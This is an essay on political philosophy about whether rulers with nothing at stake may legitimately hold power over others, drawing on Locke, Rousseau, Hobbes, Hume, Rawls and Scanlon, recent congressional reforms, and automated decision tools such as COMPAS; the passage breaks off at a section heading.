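# Should decision makers with nothing at stake hold power over those who do?

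## What it means to have something at stake

A decision maker has something at stake in a decision when the result can make their own life better or worse. Many people who hold power over others have little at stake in how they use it. Judges do not serve the sentences they impose, and ministers set the rates of benefits they will never claim. Software now also helps decide who gets bail, credit or a visa. Political philosophers and constitutional lawyers have long disagreed about whether having little at stake is a fault or a safeguard. Part of the disagreement is about whether people decide better when their decisions can affect them. The rest is about what gives someone the right to rule, and whether good results are enough.

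Most people accept that lawmakers should live under the laws they make and that judges should have no interest in the cases they decide. They therefore seem to want some people in power to have a stake in their decisions and others to have none.

When Congress began to regulate employers through the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, it exempted itself, and it continued to exempt itself from employment laws for decades. Roll Call's *Living under the laws they make* (2025) describes how cleaners, police officers and Library of Congress researchers who worked for the legislature lacked protections that other employers owed their staff. The Congressional Accountability Act ended many of these exemptions in January 1995, after passing the Senate by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 390 to 0. Charles Grassley of Iowa, its sponsor in the Senate, said that constituents kept asking him why members of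 Congress did not live under the same laws as everyone else. But he also wrote in 1998 that self-regulation by members was not credible without "a disinterested and neutral third party".

So the same senator wanted lawmakers to have a stake and the enforcer to have none. These positions are consistent because "stake" has two meanings here. The lawmakers' stake is that the rule will apply to them as it does to other employers. An enforcer's stake would be something specific to that enforcer, such as a friendship with the member under investigation.

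The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, compares two kinds of rules that guard against self-dealing. Some leave officials unsure who will gain from a decision, and others prohibit conflicts of interest. He concludes that they "pursue similar ends by nearly opposite means". The first kind works through uncertainty. For example, legislators who must write laws in general terms run some risk, perhaps a small one, that a law will apply to them or their friends, and the risk tempers their hostility to people they dislike. A conflict-of-interest rule works through certainty, because the judge knows that neither outcome will bring any personal gain.

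### Power, authority and legitimacy

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines power over others as the ability to shape their prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. A landlord who can evict a tenant has this power, and so does a visa officer. On this definition, power always involves some lack of reciprocity. Elections and appeals give people some control in return, but a visa applicant has none during the interview.

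In the descriptive sense set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority*, a state has authority if it keeps public order and people generally obey its commands because many of them, or at least the officials among them, think it has the right to command. A gang that controls a street by threats alone has power but not authority in this sense. The police have authority there if residents mostly do as officers ask because they think the officers have the right to ask.

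Experts have a different kind of authority, which is easy to confuse with the authority to give orders. A doctor who advises a patient to stay at home gives the patient a reason to believe that staying at home is wise, which the patient may ignore, whereas a health officer who orders a quarantine claims to impose a duty. People disagree about whether knowing best could ever entitle someone to give orders. Defenders of the competence view, which holds that reliably good decisions are enough to justify power, think it could.

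From here on, "legitimacy" means the right to exercise power over others. People may accept a ruler who lacks this right, or resent one who has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber instead used the word for the acceptance itself, a belief among the ruled that lends prestige to those in charge. Lazar calls the right to exercise power "authority" and uses "legitimacy" for staying within the limits on its use.

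According to *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), writers on automated decision systems often conflate legitimacy with public acceptance, or with other values such as fairness, accuracy, expertise and efficiency. Suppose a poll finds that applicants accept new software that decides visa applications, and an audit finds that it is accurate. Someone could agree with both findings and still ask who gave the software, or the ministry behind it, the right to decide.

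### Four kinds of stake

Several different ties between officials and the public are called a stake. *Subjection to the rule* means that a rule binds the person who makes or applies it, as when a city councillor has to pay a parking charge they voted for. *Exposure to the outcome* means that the decision maker gains or loses together with the people affected, whether or not any rule binds them all, as when the engineer who runs a town's waterworks drinks the town's water. *Answerability* means that other people can question, remove or punish the decision maker, as a school board can dismiss a head teacher.

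A *private interest* is a stake that sets the decision maker apart from the people affected, such as a bribe, a relative in the dispute, or a fee that depends on the verdict. The decision maker need not gain money personally. *Sometimes Constitutional Jurisprudence Requires Breaking A Sweat*, from the Constitutional Accountability Center, describes a 1972 case in which the mayor of Monroeville also presided over a court that could impose fines. The fines went into the town's general budget, for which he was responsible. The US Supreme Court thought that this responsibility might make him want to keep the fines coming, and that the arrangement compromised the fairness of his court.

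The Monroeville case also shows that the same stake can align a decision maker with some of the people he affects and set him against others. The mayor shared his concern for the town's budget with its taxpayers when he set its spending, but that concern set him against the defendants he tried.

Members of Congress are now arguing about which financial stakes they should be allowed to hold. The Stop Insider Trading Act would forbid members, their spouses and their dependent children to buy individual stocks, though they could keep the stocks they already own and sell them after giving public notice. The House passed it in July 2026, but it stalled in the Senate on 30 September with 53 of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats objected to a voter-identification clause that House Republicans had added, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers' stock trading bill falls short in Senate* (2026). A Republican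 congressman then reintroduced the bill, and the House cleared the way to consider it on 2 December, as Shawn Griffiths reports in *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back* (2026).

The version that reached the Senate exempts widely held investment funds, which makes sense given the distinction between exposure and private interest. A member with savings in a broad fund gains when business in general does well, as does everyone else with such savings. But a subsidy to a single drug company benefits a member who owns its shares, even if taxpayers and the company's rivals lose. The distinction is imperfect, since many voters own no funds.

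Officials can have any of these ties without the others. From 1938 to 1995, members of the House were answerable to voters every two years, but much of the labor law they wrote did not bind them. A federal judge with life tenure must obey the traffic laws on the drive home from court, but voters cannot remove the judge for a bad ruling on those laws. The waterworks engineer is exposed to the outcome, although no rule about water treatment governs what the engineer does at home. A consultant from another city whose fee rises with each contract the town signs has only a private interest.

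Subjection without exposure is the easiest combination to miss because it looks like equality. Vermeule imagines a statute that imposes the death penalty on everyone who has stolen in the past. It names nobody and covers the legislators too, but they know whether they and their allies have ever stolen. If they have not, the burden can fall only on outsiders. In a milder and fairly common case, a wealthy legislator who votes to cut unemployment benefit lives under the same benefit rules as everyone else but will probably never be affected by them.

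A decision maker can also have something at stake without being able to exploit it. An official who regulates the stock market may put her assets in a blind trust, whose trustee manages them without telling her what it holds. She still gains or loses with her portfolio, but she does not know which decisions would help it, so she cannot use them to benefit herself.

James Madison distinguished answerability from subjection in 1788. In *The Federalist 57*, a newspaper essay generally attributed to him, he replied to critics who feared that the new House of Representatives would draw its members from the class with least sympathy for ordinary people. Madison listed several ties between members and voters. He put most weight on frequent elections, without which he thought the other safeguards "very insufficient". He separately noted that members could make no law that would not apply fully to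 themselves and their friends. He relied mainly on the vigilance of the American people to stop members from writing exemptions for themselves, and said that a people who tolerated such a law would be ready to tolerate "any thing but liberty". Americans later tolerated Congress's exemptions from labor laws for more than half a century.

### Three reasons for wanting rulers to have a stake

The simplest reason to want decision makers to have a stake is that it improves their decisions. Rulers who feel the effects of a rule learn things about it that they would not learn from any report, and they have a motive to fix what is wrong. Madison expected shared laws to create a "communion of interests and sympathy of sentiments" between rulers and people. Grassley hoped that having to comply with federal employment law themselves would give members of Congress an incentive to change the parts they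 found unnecessary and burdensome. A stake may also make officials work harder. Vermeule warns that rules that suppress self-interest can reduce officials' activity as well as their bias, so a perfectly neutral official may do too little. But self-interest can also distort judgment, which is why judges should not have a financial stake in their cases.

Researchers can test this reason fairly directly by comparing the decisions of officials who have a stake with those of similar officials who have none. Preferably, chance would have determined who had a stake, since people who seek one out may differ in other ways. Researchers would also need a standard of good decisions that does not assume the answer. For example, if officials with sons of military age vote against conscription, they may be seeing the harms of war more clearly or protecting their sons.

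The 1995 act is a weak test of this sort, and it did not go as Grassley hoped. Over the next thirty years, Congress left federal labor statutes mostly alone, and where it changed them it mostly added protections. That doesn't refute the general claim, because there was no exempt Congress to compare with the real one, and members may have found the rules less burdensome than Grassley expected. Members also had less at stake than it seemed, since their offices have paid some awards and settlements from a taxpayer-funded account. And the act put members in the position of employers. It gave them some experience of a small business owner's burdens, but not of cleaning the Capitol at night behind chained doors, which was common practice until the act's new safety inspections.

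Another reason for wanting rulers to have a stake is that it can reassure citizens, who cannot see into an official's mind and often lack the knowledge to judge a policy on its merits. An official who accepts the same terms as citizens gives them some reason to think the terms are meant in good faith. Grassley's constituents seem to have wanted at least that much, as did the voters Madison was trying to reassure. A stake can provide this reassurance even when the official would have decided well without one.

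Surveys and experiments on trust are relevant to assurance because they can show whether people comply more readily, or complain less, when they know that the decision maker is in the same position. But trust alone would not be enough, since a stake might give people false comfort without changing how officials behave. The evidence must also show that the stake is a reliable sign of good faith. Even then, it would establish only that people have good reason to believe their rulers mean well, not that those rulers have a right to rule.

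Some people think that rulers owe it to the ruled to share their position, whatever the results. "It's a moral issue," Grassley told Roll Call. Imagine that Congress had stayed exempt from labor laws after 1995, but had written excellent ones and convinced everyone of its good faith. No one could then object that the laws were bad or that Congress couldn't be trusted. A Capitol cleaner might still object that members had treated themselves as a separate class, bound by different laws from everyone else. Lazar expresses a more general worry that power places some people above others and so threatens their standing as equals. His remedy is authorisation, usually through democratic procedures, together with limits on what the powerful may do and ways to challenge them. He does not ask that they share the fate of those they govern. Whether equality also requires this has to be argued, because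 measuring outcomes could not settle it.

Facts matter less to this reason, but we still have to find out whether officials really are exempt, whether the people under them have any control in return, and whether a formally equal rule burdens everybody or only the poor. We need those findings to know which arrangement we are judging, but they can't establish that people are entitled to a better one.

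### Decision makers that could not have had a stake

AI systems make these questions harder. When a human official has no stake, that is usually an accident of law or luck. Congress was exempt from labor law until it voted to end the exemption. A magistrate who has never been in jail could be arrested tomorrow, and could certainly have been born into a family where arrests were common. Human beings nearly always have some shared vulnerability, meaning that decision makers could themselves suffer what they impose on others, however well the powerful insulate themselves.

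A program that recommends whether to release a defendant before trial may not have even this. It has no freedom to lose, and no job or children to worry about in detention. A legislature could not fix this by passing a counterpart of the 1995 act, because the rule about pre-trial detention cannot affect a program. Operators can inspect the program, switch it off or replace it, so it is open to correction in that sense. But holding human officials accountable works partly because they fear losing office, and it is far from obvious that a program has anything to fear.

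On Lazar's account, people hold the power, and computational systems are their means of exercising it. He gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that informs pre-trial detention decisions in the United States. The chief executive of the company that owns it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to build in one conception of fairness instead of another. Before such tools existed, an individual could have done that only through the legislature or the courts. The executive could in principle be arrested, and also has a commercial interest in selling the product, so the program and its makers may differ in the four kinds of stake. The program comes close to the ideal set by the rule for judges, since it takes no bribes and has no relatives on trial, although its makers' interests may shape what it does. It falls further short of the rule for lawmakers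 than any exempt member of Congress did.

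## What the classic social contract writers required of rulers

John Locke argued in 1689 that lawmakers should live under their own laws, and in 1762 Jean-Jacques Rousseau built a theory of the state around a stricter version of that rule. James Madison wrote in 1788 that people had always thought the rule one of the strongest bonds between rulers and ruled. Locke and Rousseau belonged to the social contract tradition, which derives the right to rule from an agreement among people who would otherwise have no government. But Thomas Hobbes, another member of the tradition, placed the ruler above the law, and Rousseau thought that the ideal person to draft a people's laws would have nothing to gain or lose from them.

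### Locke's lawmakers go home

In section 4 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke describes people without a government as equals, among whom all power is reciprocal. Everyone judging their own disputes causes trouble, so they set up a common judge to whom anyone can appeal. Locke concludes in sections 90 to 94 that absolute monarchy is not a form of civil government, because a subject whom the monarch has robbed has nobody to appeal to. The two are back where they were before there was any government, except that the monarch now has an army. Locke compares people who would agree to this to people who guard against polecats and foxes but feel safe with lions.

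Locke knew that some early societies had trusted a single ruler because the man was upright and wise, and he did not say they had misjudged him. In his account, the arrangement failed because power passed to successors "of another Stamp".

A legislature could also prey on its subjects. Sections 138 and 143 contain Locke's argument about how to prevent this:

1. People who both make the laws and carry them out can exempt themselves, or shape the laws to their own advantage.
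2. They then come to have a separate interest from everyone else, and tend to enrich themselves at the others' expense.
3. A well-ordered state therefore gives lawmaking to an assembly whose members meet, make laws and separate, while somebody else carries the laws out.
4. Once they have separated, the members are ordinary subjects under the laws they made.
5. This gives them a reason to make laws for the public good, which Locke calls "a new and near tie upon them".

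In step 4, the lawmakers' stake is that they are subject to the laws they make. Step 5 also requires that those laws could leave them worse off, though Locke doesn't spell this out. Otherwise, having to obey a law gives its makers no reason to take care over it. Section 138 is about property, and Locke seems to assume that the assembly's members own some, so that a careless tax will affect them when they return home. An assembly of people without land could return home as subjects every year and still tax land as heavily as it liked.

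Step 3 also leaves a gap, because having other people enforce the law stops the members from quietly excusing themselves later but not from writing an exemption into it at the start, as Congress did in 1938. To prevent this, Locke has to limit what laws may contain. In section 142 he demands the same rule for rich and poor, and for the favourite at court and the countryman at the plough. In section 149 he says the people may remove or alter a legislature that breaks its trust. This makes the legislature answerable, but the remedy is drastic, because he adds that the people cannot use this power until the government has dissolved.

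Locke did not require everyone with power to share the dangers they impose. In section 139, he says that a sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, and a general may have the soldier executed for deserting, but neither may take a penny of the soldier's money. The army needs obedience to preserve itself and the country, and the soldier's money has nothing to do with that. In this example, the purpose of the power sets its limits, whether or not the general shares the risk. Similarly, section 160 gives the executive a discretion, called prerogative, to act for the public good without the law's permission and sometimes against the law. Locke's requirement to live under the laws applies mostly to the people who make them.

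### Madison adds friends and elections

Three of Madison's five ties between members of the House and their voters don't depend on whether the laws affect the members. He expected voters to choose people of some merit, who would feel grateful for the honour and whose vanity would attach them to the system that had raised them. His fourth tie, frequent elections, resembles Locke's idea of legislators returning to private life, since members know that they must "descend to the level from which they were raised". But Locke wanted that return to bring lawmakers under the law, while Madison used it as a threat that members could escape by serving well enough to win another term.

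The fifth tie is that lawmakers are bound by the same laws as everyone else. Madison expected this to create sympathy as well as common interests between them and the people, and he thought that every government without both degenerates into tyranny. His psychological claim is stronger than Locke's, which was that lawmakers who live under their own laws have a reason to avoid bad ones.

The words "and their friends" extend exposure to members who are too rich or too old for a law to touch, such as an elderly congressman with grandsons who votes on conscription. But concern for friends is often a private interest. A member whose friends own distilleries may have a reason to oppose a liquor tax that falls fully on them, even if the public would benefit. Madison knew of the general problem, and wrote in *Federalist* 10 that lawmakers are often parties to the causes they decide. His argument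 in *Federalist* 57 needs both subjection and exposure, and it relies on answerability to voters to keep lawmakers from exempting themselves.

### Rousseau's equal conditions

Rousseau, in *The Social Contract*, asks for more than Locke or Madison, because he holds that the people must make the laws themselves and that nobody can represent their will. In book I, chapter 6, he has each person hand over all their rights to the whole community. He argues that this would not lead to oppression because everyone does so on the same conditions, so nobody has an interest in making those conditions burdensome to others.

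In book II, chapter 4 of The Social Contract, Rousseau argues that self-preference leads citizens voting on a general law to fair terms, because each of them submits to the conditions he imposes on others. Each voter knows that the law will apply to him, so he thinks of himself when he considers what "each" citizen must do. The argument doesn't require anyone to be generous, but it does require the law to affect the voters in roughly similar ways. Otherwise, self-interest would lead them to vote for different things.

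A law that applies to everyone on the same terms often burdens some people more than others. If most people in a town never drink, they can ban alcohol for everybody and give up nothing. Rousseau saw part of the problem. He said the sovereign people may never lay heavier charges on one subject than on another, and in chapter 3 he warned that a faction large enough to outvote the rest destroys the common interest on which good laws depend. Yet in chapter 6 he allows a law to create privileges and classes of citizens, and to set the qualifications for them, provided that it names nobody. A law granting privileges to owners of more than a thousand acres would pass this test, even though the owners would know who they were. Vermeule's imaginary statute against past thieves has the same weakness. Generality protects people only when voters cannot tell in advance whether a law will benefit or burden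 them.

Rousseau also thought that an assembly that decides fairly on matters affecting everyone may decide badly about one person. When the citizens of Athens voted to honour one man and punish another, they were dealing with something "foreign to us", and they no longer had the equal stake that had kept them fair. The citizens may decide that murderers should die, because each of them wants protection from murderers and accepts the same penalty if he becomes one. Rousseau adds that nobody who accepts this expects to be hanged. But the citizens may not try a particular defendant themselves and can only give someone else the power to do so. Like Grassley, though for different reasons, Rousseau wants the people who make the law to share a stake in it and a separate official to apply it.

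### Hobbes's ruler above the law

Hobbes also starts from shared vulnerability. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others, so people without a common power over them live in fear of each other. They escape by agreeing among themselves to obey one ruler, who may be a single person or an assembly. According to chapter 18, the ruler is not a party to this agreement, makes no promise to the subjects, and so can't break one. Each subject has also authorised in advance everything the ruler does. A subject who complains of injustice by the ruler is therefore complaining about his own act, and subjects may not punish or depose the ruler.

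Hobbes argued that a sovereign, whether a king or an assembly, is not bound by its own laws because it can repeal any that become a nuisance. As he puts it in chapter 26, *Of Civil Laws*, "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". Locke's scheme partly avoids this problem, because a member who has gone home cannot repeal a law alone, and other officials will enforce it against him until the assembly meets again. This protection is weaker if the members can easily reassemble and change the law without anyone objecting.

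Hobbes nevertheless cares about what rulers stand to lose. He gives his first reason for preferring monarchy in chapter 19, *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*. Everyone who holds public power also has private interests, and mostly puts them first when the two conflict, so the public does best where public and private interest are most closely united. A king cannot be rich or secure if his subjects are poor or too divided to fight a war, whereas a corrupt member of an assembly may gain more from treachery or civil war than from general prosperity. Hobbes applies the same test to the choice of a regent for a child king. If the last king left no instructions, the regent should be the person with the most interest in preserving the child's authority and the least to gain from the child's death.

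Hobbes's king has a stake in the sense that the outcome affects him, but he is neither subject to the law nor answerable to his subjects. Hobbes says that the ruler has the same power in a monarchy, an aristocracy and a democracy, and that these forms differ in how well they produce peace and security. He thinks monarchy works better because of the king's interest in his subjects, but that the king's right to rule comes from their authorisation. An authorised assembly would have the same right even if its members had much weaker reasons to care about the public.

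Hobbes's argument has a flaw even as a claim about results, and he partly concedes it. A king's wealth depends on how his subjects do in total, so he can ruin a few of them and stay rich. Hobbes admits that a monarch may strip any subject of everything he owns to enrich a favourite, and calls this "a great and inevitable inconvenience", though he thinks assemblies have more favourites to enrich. In section 93, Locke compares absolute monarchs who keep order among their subjects to an owner who stops his working animals from hurting each other. The owner has a stake in the animals' health and will look after them for as long as he profits from it, but this gives them no protection against the owner himself.

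### Rousseau's outsider who drafts the laws

In "The Legislator" (*The Social Contract*, book II, chapter 7), Rousseau asks who could discover the best rules for a people. His ideal is an intelligence that sees all human passions without feeling any of them and knows our nature thoroughly without sharing it. Its happiness would not depend on us, but it would be willing to concern itself with ours. He concludes that "it would take gods to give men laws." His nearest human examples are people who had given up their stake or never had one. Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, resigned the throne before he began. Most Greek towns asked foreigners to draw up their laws, and Rousseau says that his native Geneva later did the same and benefited.

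Rousseau says the lawgiver, who drafts the laws, has no right to enact them and must not govern the people who will live under them. He fears that a lawgiver who also commanded people would use the laws to serve his own passions. His other reason applies even to a faultless lawgiver. Under the original agreement, only the general will, the will of the citizens as a body for their common good, can bind anyone, and nobody can be sure that one individual's will agrees with it until the people have voted freely. The people cannot give up their right to vote on the laws even if they want to. He also says in chapter 6 that nothing a man commands on his own initiative can be a law, "whoever he be".

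If Rousseau is right, being good at drafting laws does not give someone the authority to impose them. Suppose a newly independent country asks a foreign jurist to write its criminal code. She has no land, relatives or enemies there, which is a good reason to ask her but not to let her enact the code. If the voters turn it down, it isn't law, however excellent it is. Rousseau can therefore accept that a detached expert may know best and still reject the competence view. In book I, chapter 2, he mocks the Roman emperor Caligula for reasoning that rulers must be superior to their peoples as shepherds are superior to sheep. Rousseau's ideal lawgiver really would be superior to the people but still would not rule them.

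The scheme is less convincing when Rousseau explains how the lawgiver wins the vote. He thinks ordinary people won't understand the reasons for good laws and will judge them by their immediate interests. The lawgiver can't rely on force or argument, so he attributes his laws to the gods, "persuading without convincing". A vote won this way is poor evidence that the people have found the laws to be in their common interest. It also gives the lawgiver much of the power that Rousseau had just denied him. Separating the power to draft laws from the power to enact them protects people only if they can understand a draft well enough to reject it.

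### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume did not think the duty to obey governments came from a contract. He explained justice, by which he chiefly meant the rules of property and promises, by its usefulness. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he tests this by imagining changes in the human condition. If nature supplied everything in abundance, or if people loved their neighbours as much as themselves, nobody would need property. In a shipwreck or a starving city, the ordinary rules of property would give way to self-preservation.

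In part i, paragraph 18, Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among us who are too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He says the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would be under no restraint of justice towards them, and they could have no rights or property against us. They would keep their possessions only by our permission. Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* (1980) notes that this passage adds a condition to those in Hume's earlier *Treatise*, which had made justice depend only on moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. The new condition is a rough equality in people's power to make others feel their resentment.

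Hume clearly meant the example to explain why people are obliged to observe justice, as well as how justice arose. He says that public utility is the only origin of justice and the only foundation of its merit, and that making justice useless would suspend the obligation to observe it. On the question of origin, people who can hurt each other have a reason to agree on rules, and people with nothing to fear have less reason. Hume adds that the boundaries of justice widen as families and then whole societies begin to deal with one another. This account of how justice arose could be true even if the rules, once they exist, ought to protect everyone.

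The stronger claim depends on whose utility counts. Hume says that rules of property would be useless here because such firmly established power never causes any inconvenience, but this is true only for the masters. The creatures would find the rules extremely useful, so if they count as part of the public, Hume's own test favors having the rules. He excludes them because society "supposes a degree of equality", but he still needs to prove that justice applies only within such a society. The example plausibly explains why the powerful might never develop rules of justice towards the weak, but it does not show that they would owe the weak no justice.

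The standard objection to Hume is that his view fails to protect the people who most need protection. A severely disabled child without relatives can't make anyone feel her resentment, so on his account she can hope for kindness but can't claim anything as her right. Hume's defenders can point out that he thought kindness was a duty too, but his own historical example suggests that this duty may offer little protection. Europeans' superiority over American Indians, he wrote, "tempted us to imagine" that they stood in the same relation to us as animals do, and Europeans threw off the restraints of both justice and humanity. His wording implies that the Europeans were mistaken. But on his theory, their mistake about justice was to overestimate their advantage. If it had been as large as they imagined, taking the Indians' land would have been unkind but not unjust.

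Hume's argument is also awkward to use against rulers who cannot be hurt. Such a ruler would be in the same position toward us as we are toward the weak creatures. By Hume's reasoning, it would owe us gentle treatment, but nothing it did to us could be unjust, so a ruler would have fewer duties the safer it was. Locke considered a very similar relationship, in which the ruler had absolute command and the subjects had no appeal. He concluded that the ruler had no civil authority and that the subjects were free to protect themselves. He could say this because he thought people had rights that did not depend on their power to retaliate.

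### Living under the law and being able to suffer

Locke, Madison and Rousseau all want lawmakers to live under general laws, while Hobbes clearly disagrees. None of the four bases the right to rule on the capacity to suffer, and several of their examples count against doing so. Locke's absolute monarch feels pain and fears death as much as any of his subjects, and so do the members of the permanent assembly that Locke distrusts. But the monarch has no law he must obey and no judge who could hear a case against him. Rousseau withholds the power to enact laws both from the godlike lawgiver, who cannot share our suffering, and from Lycurgus, who was human, so this inability cannot be his reason.

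Having something to lose matters in these arguments because it makes subjection to the law effective. Locke's legislators take care over taxes because they will have to pay them, and Rousseau's citizens vote for fair terms because they don't want to suffer under unfair ones. If a law could not harm one of its makers, that lawmaker would be subject to it in name only, and being subject to it would give them no motive to make it good. Locke and Madison did not rely on this motive alone even for human lawmakers, and both left the people with a way to remove lawmakers from power.

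## Whether modern contractualism requires shared vulnerability

In *Political Liberalism* (2005), the philosopher John Rawls wrote that his earlier book *A Theory of Justice* (1971) developed the social contract idea of Locke, Rousseau and Kant. Rawls treated the contract as hypothetical and asked which terms people would agree to under fair conditions. Others in the same tradition have asked which terms nobody has good reason to refuse. Both approaches are forms of contractualism, the view that rules and power must be justifiable to each person subject to them.

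Someone who holds this view might conclude that rulers must share the vulnerability of the people they rule. The argument could go like this:

1. Power over people must be justifiable to each person subject to it.
2. Only someone who could bear a burden can sincerely justify it to the people who have to bear it.
3. So rulers must be able to bear the burdens they impose.

Premise 1 is contractualism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains, contractualists often start from the idea that nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's authority. They conclude that people who make rules for others owe them a justification they could accept.

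The argument also assumes that rulers have to give the justification themselves, which isn't obvious. A speed limit may be justified even if the minister who set it was only copying a neighbouring country. Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, mostly grants the assumption, because he thinks officials have a moral duty to explain their reasons to citizens on fundamental political questions. So the argument depends mainly on premise 2, which contractualist writers support less than one might expect.

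### Choosing without knowing one's place

Rawls imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, religion, attitude to risk or generation, so nobody can tailor the principles in their own favour. Rawls thinks they would insist on equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would then allow inequalities of wealth only where these most benefit the worst off.

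Premise 2 seems to fit this account well, since each chooser takes a burden seriously only because it could turn out to be theirs. Rawls also says that nobody may agree in good faith to principles they could not bear to keep if they ended up in the worst position. A being that could never be poor or enslaved would pass this test whatever it agreed to, so its agreement would not show whether the terms were bearable.

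But someone reasoning from Rawls's original position need not share this vulnerability. Rawls says that anyone can enter the position at any time by reasoning within its limits. A billionaire who is certain never to be poor will reach the same principles as a cleaner if she reasons correctly. In later work, Rawls described the choosers as trustees for the citizens they represent, and as artificial persons invented for a thought experiment. A trustee needs to know what those citizens could bear, but need not be able to bear it herself.

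Rawls also keeps part of the veil in place after the principles are settled. His ideal legislators know the general facts about their society but nothing about their own position in it. Judges and administrators, who come last, know everything, because by then they only have to apply rules that others have made. Rawls does not ask for officials at either stage to have a personal stake in what they decide. He wants nearly the reverse for legislators, who are supposed to reason as if they did not know which law would help them.

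Rawls does object to some exemptions. He argues that only the defence of everyone's equal liberties could justify conscription, so he rejects a draft that excuses students for the sake of social efficiency. A draft that excused legislators would fail for the same reason. Where basic liberties are at stake, then, he requires decision makers to be subject to the rules they make, but not to be personally affected by the outcome. A seventy-year-old legislator may vote for a draft even though she is too old to be called up.

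### Reciprocity between citizens

Rawls's later work depends less on the veil of ignorance and more on the criterion of reciprocity. People who propose terms of cooperation must believe that their fellow citizens could reasonably agree to them as free equals, not just give in because they were manipulated or in a weaker position. Rawls gives the example of Michael Servetus, the theologian whom Geneva burned for heresy in 1553. Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted him dead, but Calvin had no reason to offer that Servetus might reasonably have accepted as an equal. Slavery also fails the test, and so does a property qualification for voting, although Rousseau's rule that laws must name nobody would have allowed one.

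The criterion leads to an account of legitimacy. *Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political* quotes the version in *Political Liberalism*, which holds that political power is fully proper only when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens may reasonably be expected to endorse. The 1997 essay also applies the test to particular laws, and adds that we must "sincerely believe" that the reasons we would offer as officials are sufficient, and reasonably think that other citizens might accept them.

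The word "sincerely" concerns what officials believe about their reasons, so it doesn't support premise 2. A health minister who has never smoked can sincerely believe that the harm to bar staff justifies a smoking ban. A minister who smokes would share the burden of the ban, but would fail the sincerity test if he privately wanted it to please a donor.

Rawls's description of reasonable citizens gives premise 2 somewhat better support. Such citizens keep to fair terms even when this goes against their own interests, provided that others do the same. A ruler whose interests no rule could ever harm would keep to the terms without effort, so the ruled would never find out whether it was reasonable or complied only because it had nothing to lose. That is a real disadvantage, but it affects only citizens' assurance. The ruler's reasons may still be good and honestly held.

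Rawls builds one kind of stake into his account from the beginning, because he describes a relation among people who enter their society by birth, leave it by death, and hold ultimate political power together. A permanent government of outsiders would not fit this description, however well it explained its decrees. But citizens who hold ultimate power can still appoint an outsider to an office. Several Pacific island states have foreign judges on their highest courts, and a retired Australian who hears appeals in Vanuatu will probably never live under most of the law he interprets. The reciprocity Rawls cares about holds among the citizens in whose name the judge decides.

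### Reasons that nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's theory is about right and wrong in general. In his 1998 book, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules for general behaviour that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. We can apply this to rulers by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that gives them power. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, calls the name "contractualism" unfortunate because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or imagined agreement. He cares instead about whether we can justify our conduct to other people.

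To apply the test, we ask what reasons a person in each affected position would have to object to a principle. We then compare the most serious objection with people's objections to the alternatives. Scanlon relies on generic reasons, which people have because of their situation, not their particular tastes. For example, a principle that lets landlords evict without notice gives tenants a generic reason to object, even if one tenant enjoys moving. Welfare matters here because a person could reasonably reject an argument that gave their well-being no weight, as Darwall notes in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*.

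Since generic reasons belong to positions, people can recognise them without expecting to occupy those positions. A landlord who owns six houses can see what is wrong with eviction without notice. The test compares the burdens on people who object to a principle with the burdens on people who would object to its alternatives. The comparison does not include whether the person proposing the principle could suffer under it, so the test gives premise 2 no direct support.

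Scanlon's contractualism does leave another route to a similar conclusion. Being ruled by someone who can't share your fate might itself be a burden, which would count against the arrangement as any other burden does. Thomas Nagel discusses the danger of circularity in his review of Scanlon's book for the *London Review of Books*. Scanlon's method works only if it doesn't covertly rely on the moral principles it is supposed to establish. We would learn nothing from the test if we counted rule by the invulnerable as a burden only because we already thought it wrong.

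### Judges, doctors and guardians

Premise 2 is false if it means that anyone who imposes a burden must be able to suffer that same burden. A 75-year-old judge who sentences a 20-year-old man to forty years in prison could not serve that sentence. Hardly anyone would infer that the judge's reasons are insincere, or that only young judges should pass long sentences. A doctor who is immune to measles after having had it may order an infected patient to stay in isolation. A guardian with a healthy heart may consent to a painful operation on a child born with a defective one. The child is too young to understand the justification, but we can still ask whether it is a good one from the child's point of view.

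It can still matter who offers a reason. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that these parents will get their child back only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. A friend of the family could decently make this argument, but the kidnapper can't, because he is the one making its second step true. A minister who says that the country can't afford better hospitals is in a similar position if he has just abolished the tax that paid for them. The objection to both men is that they made their own premise true, not that they are invulnerable. The kidnapper may have children who could be kidnapped too.

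A defender of premise 2 could weaken it so that rulers need only be vulnerable to burdens of the same general kind. The old judge could go to prison for the rest of his life, the doctor could catch something else, and the guardian may need an operation one day. This version avoids the counterexamples, but only because every human being satisfies it. Ordinary cases therefore can't show whether vulnerability entitles these people to decide or is just something they all happen to have.

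Rousseau's imaginary lawgiver, who understands human passions without feeling them, is a better test. Suppose such a being knew exactly how bad prison is, cared about the prisoner, and believed the sentence was necessary. Its justification would seem sincere in any ordinary sense. One could reply that nobody understands suffering that well without being able to suffer. That may be true, and it would be a good reason to distrust the lawgiver's judgment. But premise 2 would then be a claim about knowledge, which evidence about the quality of decisions could in principle overturn.

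### Fair play

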